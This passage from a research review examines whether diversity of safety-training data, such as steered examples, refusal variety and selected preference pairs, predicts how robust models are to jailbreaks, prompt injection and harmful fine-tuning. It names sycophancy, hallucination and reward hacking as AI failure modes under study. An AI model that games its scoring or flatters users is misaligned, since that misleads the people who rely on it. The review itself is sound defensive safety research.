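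López-Ávila and colleagues don't claim recovering the prompts led to a better final model. But a count of categories or a diversity score for the remaining 80% could still look good even if most of the lost prompts were of one kind. SIGMA's filter carries a similar risk, because it drops a prompt when none of the 16 candidate answers satisfies the whole specification. Developers can check for this by sorting discarded prompts into the same categories as the retained ones and publishing the share lost from each.

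## Where diversity was measured in safety training, did it predict the result?

Only a few studies have compared a diversity score for safety data with the results of training on that data. In the most direct comparison, a quality score combined with a diversity measure predicted the results slightly better than the quality score alone. But that study trained classifiers to detect bad answers, not assistants that have to behave well.

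### Synthetic examples for safety classifiers

A classifier that flags flattery or abuse needs training examples of them, but well-behaved models rarely produce any. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues, 2026) generated such examples by activation steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to a model's internal activity while it writes. This pushes the text towards a chosen trait, and a strength setting controls how hard it pushes.

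The traits were sycophancy, toxicity, hallucination and unfaithfulness, which here means contradicting or going beyond a supplied document. The researchers computed steering vectors with four methods and generated text with two models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Stronger steering usually made the answers more repetitive. In seven of the eight combinations of model and trait, diversity measured by compression fell as steering strength rose.

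The classifiers were trained only on text from the smaller model. Combining four traits, four methods and seven strengths gave 112 training sets, or 28 per trait. In each set, steered answers replaced the original bad answers, while the good answers stayed the same. Each classifier was scored by AUROC, the probability that it rates a random bad answer as more suspicious than a random good one. Guessing gives a score of 0.5.

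Researchers usually judge steered text by its success (how clearly it shows the intended trait) and its coherence. Deshpande and colleagues combined the two in a harmonic mean, which is low if either is low. They then added one of three diversity measures as a third component. One of these, MTLD, measures how long a text continues before its vocabulary becomes repetitive. The table shows Pearson correlations with AUROC.

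| Score | Sycophancy | Unfaithfulness | Hallucination | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success alone | -0.41 | -0.57 | -0.77 | -0.79 |
| Coherence alone | -0.69 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Success and coherence | 0.38 | -0.05 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| The same plus MTLD | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| The same plus compression | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| The same plus n-gram diversity | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.43 |

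Adding n-gram diversity raised the correlation for every trait, but with 28 training sets per trait the figures are imprecise. To get a confidence interval for a correlation $r$, statisticians convert it to

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

which has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n-3}$, or 0.2 here. For sycophancy, $r = 0.43$ gives $z = 0.46$, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.85. Converted back, the correlation could be anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.69. The interval for the two-part score's 0.38 is 0.01 to 0.66, so the improvement is tiny compared with the uncertainty in either figure. For unfaithfulness, the interval around 0.27 runs from -0.11 to 0.58 and includes zero. All these intervals are probably too narrow, because neighbouring strengths of the same method produce similar text and the 28 results aren't independent.

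For three of the four traits, coherence alone predicted AUROC much better than any combined score. But for sycophancy, more coherent text was associated with worse classifiers, so a developer who relied on coherence could choose badly. Deshpande and colleagues recommend the three-part score because its correlation was positive for all four traits. This advantage is modest, since the two-part score's correlation was positive for three traits and close to zero for the fourth.

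The largest gain, for toxicity, has little practical value. All 28 steered training sets gave an AUROC between 0.77 and 0.81, while simply prompting the model to write toxic text gave 0.84. A better score would only have helped a developer choose among steered sets that all did worse than prompting.

The paper reports no correlation for diversity alone, so how well diversity predicts the result by itself is unknown. Steering strength also affects success, coherence and diversity at the same time. With one steering method, the AUROC for hallucination fell from 0.99 to 0.65 as the strength rose from 0.4 to 1.0. A diversity measure may help mainly by detecting text that excessive steering has broken, which would not show that a wider range of examples makes a better classifier.

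The experiment couldn't have tested the effect of a wider range of situations, because every steered training set for a given trait contained responses to the same prompts, and all three diversity measures only count or compare words. The test items came from the same collections as the training data, so the results didn't depend on whether a classifier could recognize a new kind of failure. The experiment with six added kinds of failure did test that.

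### Narrow refusals and later training

The theory of fine-tuning that Huang and colleagues developed contains a diversity measure that ecologists would recognize, although the researchers never computed it for their data. In the simplest version, an answer is a single word and $S$ is the probability that it is safe. Let $a_i$ be the probability of word $i$ among the model's safe answers, $b_i$ its probability among the unsafe ones, and $t_i$ its share of the new training data. If training on one word leaves the scores of other words alone, a small training step changes $S$ by about

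$$\Delta S \approx \eta\, S(1-S)\left[\sum_i (a_i - b_i)\,t_i \;-\; S\sum_i a_i^2 \;+\; (1-S)\sum_i b_i^2\right]$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The first sum is the pull of the new data. The other two depend only on the model's current answers, and Huang and colleagues call their combined effect the rebound force. The narrowness term for safe answers, $\sum a_i^2$, is the Simpson concentration, so its reciprocal is the Hill number of order 2.

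Suppose a model is safe 90% of the time and spreads its unsafe answers evenly over 20 words, and the new data are unrelated to safety, so the first sum is zero. If the model always refuses with the same word, the bracket equals $-0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.05 = -0.895$. If it spreads its refusals evenly over ten words, the bracket equals $-0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.05 = -0.085$, and training on the unrelated data reduces safety about a tenth as fast as it does with a single refusal word.

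In the general version, training on one word also affects others. A table $K$, the kernel, describes how strongly, and the narrowness term becomes $\sum_{i,j} a_i K_{ij} a_j$. If $K$ were a similarity table with values from 0 to 1 and 1s on the diagonal, the reciprocal of this sum would be Leinster and Cobbold's diversity of order 2. Ten refusals with a pairwise similarity of 0.9 would then lower the narrowness term only from 1 to 0.91, so variety would help only to the extent that the model treats the versions as different. The match with ecology is only an analogy, because the real kernel comes from gradients, isn't normalized this way, and also compares the contexts of training examples with those of test prompts.

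To test the prediction, Huang and colleagues paired the same harmful prompts, from a collection called HEx-PHI, with four sets of safe answers:

- one fixed sentence for every prompt;
- a random choice from ten short refusals;
- answers written by the model Qwen3-8B;
- those answers rewritten in ten styles, such as playful, poetic and technical.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B on each set, then trained the resulting models on either unsafe answers or Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. Models trained on the more varied sets reached higher safety rates in the first stage. In the second stage, models trained on the narrower sets lost their safety faster, even when the researchers compared them at the same safety rate. This happened with Alpaca as well as the unsafe answers, so a developer who later fine-tunes a model on harmless data has a reason to care about the variety of its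 refusals.

The researchers ranked the four sets by how they had made them, though measuring diversity would have been easy for the two simplest. If the ten short refusals are equally common, their order-2 diversity is 10 when counted as whole sentences. But the theory works one word or word piece at a time, and four of the ten begin with "I'm". Counted by first word, their diversity is only 3.8.

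The sets also differ in more than variety, because the two broader ones contain full answers from a capable model and the other two contain one-sentence refusals. The fairest comparisons are therefore between one refusal sentence and ten, and between the original answers and the rewritten ones. The safety tests used the same HEx-PHI prompts as the training, so the experiment shows how well safe behaviour survives later training, not whether it extends to new requests.

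Reported correlations are stronger for the variety of a model's outputs, which is distinct from the variety of its training data. *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025) reports that lower entropy in the answers generated at test time correlated with more successful attacks on four models, with coefficients from -0.61 to -0.84.

### Choosing preference pairs by their geometry

A developer can also select safety data with a diversity measure and see whether the trained model improves. *DOG-DPO* (Zhang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) did this with 259,000 preference pairs from five safety datasets, selecting pairs for direct preference optimization, a training method that doesn't use a reward model.

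The method represents each pair by the embedding of the preferred answer minus the embedding of the rejected one. This difference vector roughly indicates how the pair would change the model. The method finds the 50 main directions of these vectors in the largest dataset, adds directions specific to each of the other datasets, and describes every pair by its squared coordinates along all of these directions. Pairs with large values count as strong signals.

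The method then adds one pair at a time, choosing mainly by how much each pair would increase the logarithm of a determinant, with a small extra weight on signal strength. The determinant measures the volume that the selected pairs span. For two equally strong pairs with a similarity of $s$, it is proportional to $1 - s^2$, so it is largest when the pairs are unrelated, falls to 19% of that value when the similarity is 0.9, and reaches zero for duplicates.

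Squaring the coordinates removes their signs, so the method, like G-Vendi, treats examples that pull a model in opposite directions as near-duplicates.

The next table gives the average success rate of attacks on the trained models across four tests. "Strength only" is the method without the determinant.

| Training data | Llama 3.2 3B, 10,000 pairs | Llama 3.2 3B, 30,000 pairs | Gemma 3 1B, 10,000 pairs | Gemma 3 1B, 30,000 pairs |
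|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 19.1% | 18.9% | 32.1% | 30.8% |
| K-means clusters | 9.3% | 10.2% | 28.7% | 25.2% |
| Strength only | 9.2% | 3.9% | 27.3% | 23.1% |
| Full method | 4.4% | 3.4% | 23.5% | 22.8% |

Without this training, attacks succeeded 25.4% of the time on the Llama model and 38.5% on the Gemma model. Training on all 259,000 pairs lowered those rates to 2.3% and 25.6%. With 11.6% of the pairs, the full method came close to that result on Llama and beat it on Gemma. Zhang and colleagues also compared it with selection by reward models, by language-model judges and by a method that starts with a trial training run. The gain doesn't seem to come from refusing more requests of every kind. After training on 30,000 selected pairs, the Llama model refused 15.7% of harmless requests on XSTest, compared with 16.3% after training on all the pairs.

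It is less clear how much of the gain comes from diversity. The comparison with random pairs doesn't isolate the effect of diversity, because the method also favours strong signals. Compared with the strength-only variant, the full method lowered attack success by about 4 to 5 percentage points at 10,000 pairs, but by no more than half a point at 30,000. The paper lists a single random seed for training. When the researchers based the main directions on a different dataset, the success rate on one test moved by up to 1.5 points, which they attributed to chance. If so, the gaps at 30,000 pairs are too small to show that diversity helped.

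The strength-only variant also ranks pairs by two separate strength scores instead of one, so it differs from the full method in more than its lack of diversity. In a cleaner comparison, Zhang and colleagues kept the features and the strength score the same and shifted all the weight from the determinant to strength. With 30,000 pairs, attack success rose from 10.5% to 25.5% on one test and from 2.9% to 21.4% on another. This is good evidence that taking only the strongest pairs is a mistake. It also means the apparent value of diversity depends heavily on the rule it is compared with.

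The mix of sources may also explain the result. Egida, a dataset made to defend against jailbreaks, makes up only 2.5% of the pool, so a random sample of 30,000 pairs would contain about 740 of its examples. A method that favors unusual directions could easily select more of them, and the attack tests consist largely of jailbreaks. No comparison method sampled randomly with a fixed share from each source, which would have shown whether rebalancing alone is enough.

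### Relevance to the threat

*SPARD* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that safety data can be too similar to the threat as well as too different from it. The paper studied an attack in which a customer fine-tunes a company's model on data that include harmful examples. Its defence checks the model on a set of safe examples after each training step and, if the model has become less safe, adjusts its parameters to correct this.

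In one experiment, the customer's data consisted of math problems mixed with 10% harmful examples from BeaverTails. The researchers varied how closely the safe examples resembled the customer's data, measured by each safe example's cosine similarity to the nearest customer example. Attack success fell from 68.8% with the least similar safe examples to 11.4% with fairly similar ones, then rose to 16.6% when the average similarity reached about 0.94.

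Chen and colleagues think the rise occurs because the most similar examples are redundant, covering only a narrow range of harms. This is plausible, but the score they varied measures how similar the safe examples are to the customer's data, not to one another, so the curve doesn't measure diversity. The safe examples came partly from BeaverTails, so their nearest neighbours in the customer's data were probably the harmful prompts rather than the mathematics problems. If so, the large initial improvement comes from the safe examples' similarity to the attack.

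The method they propose uses both properties. It favours sets of safe examples for which the following product is large:

$$\prod_i q_i^{2\beta} \times \det(L)$$

Here $q_i$ is the similarity of safe example $i$ to the customer's data, $L$ is the table of similarities among the safe examples, and $\beta$ sets the weight of relevance. If $\beta$ is 0, only diversity counts. A diverse set of safe examples unrelated to the attack would have done badly in the experiment. This is a reason to report coverage of the expected threats alongside any diversity score.

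### More examples or more variety?

Dataset size is often used as a proxy for diversity, but it predicted little in the largest available collection of alignment experiments. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, AI agents at Anthropic proposed 1,601 training methods against ten kinds of failure. The researchers could extract the training set size for 1,449 of these methods and compared it with each method's safety score. For seven of the ten failures, the Spearman correlation was between -0.12 and 0.11.

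The number of examples rose clearly with the score in only one of the three exceptions, power-seeking, where it went from an average of 286 in the worst tenth of methods to 530 in the best. For hallucination, the correlation was 0.66, but the best tenth used only about 4% more examples than the worst. For reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, the correlation of 0.44 is based on only 34 methods.

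The methods compared also differed in their training objectives and in how they filtered data, so adding examples to a fixed method might still help. Nobody measured the diversity of the datasets, so the result doesn't show that variety would have worked where size did not. It is consistent with that idea, though, because about 94% of the methods used examples produced by templates or programs, which can add many examples but few new situations.

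The training objective can matter more than the data. In one set of runs to reduce sycophancy, the agents could build any data they liked but had to use ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Their best method closed 4.5% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. When they could also train the model to stay close to the output of a frozen copy of itself, their best method closed 18.7%. With no restrictions, their best method closed 26.4%. Each condition had only one run, but the differences are large.

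The same paper shows why the choice of outcome matters when testing a diversity score. The agents normally had to improve scores on several benchmarks at once. When one team worked against prompt injection (instructions hidden in the material a model reads) with a single benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection tests it closed 2.0% and -11.9%, meaning the model got worse on the second. Three larger teams that each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark also made almost no progress, on average, on tests they hadn't seen. A diversity score that correlates with results on one safety benchmark could likewise fail to predict results on others.
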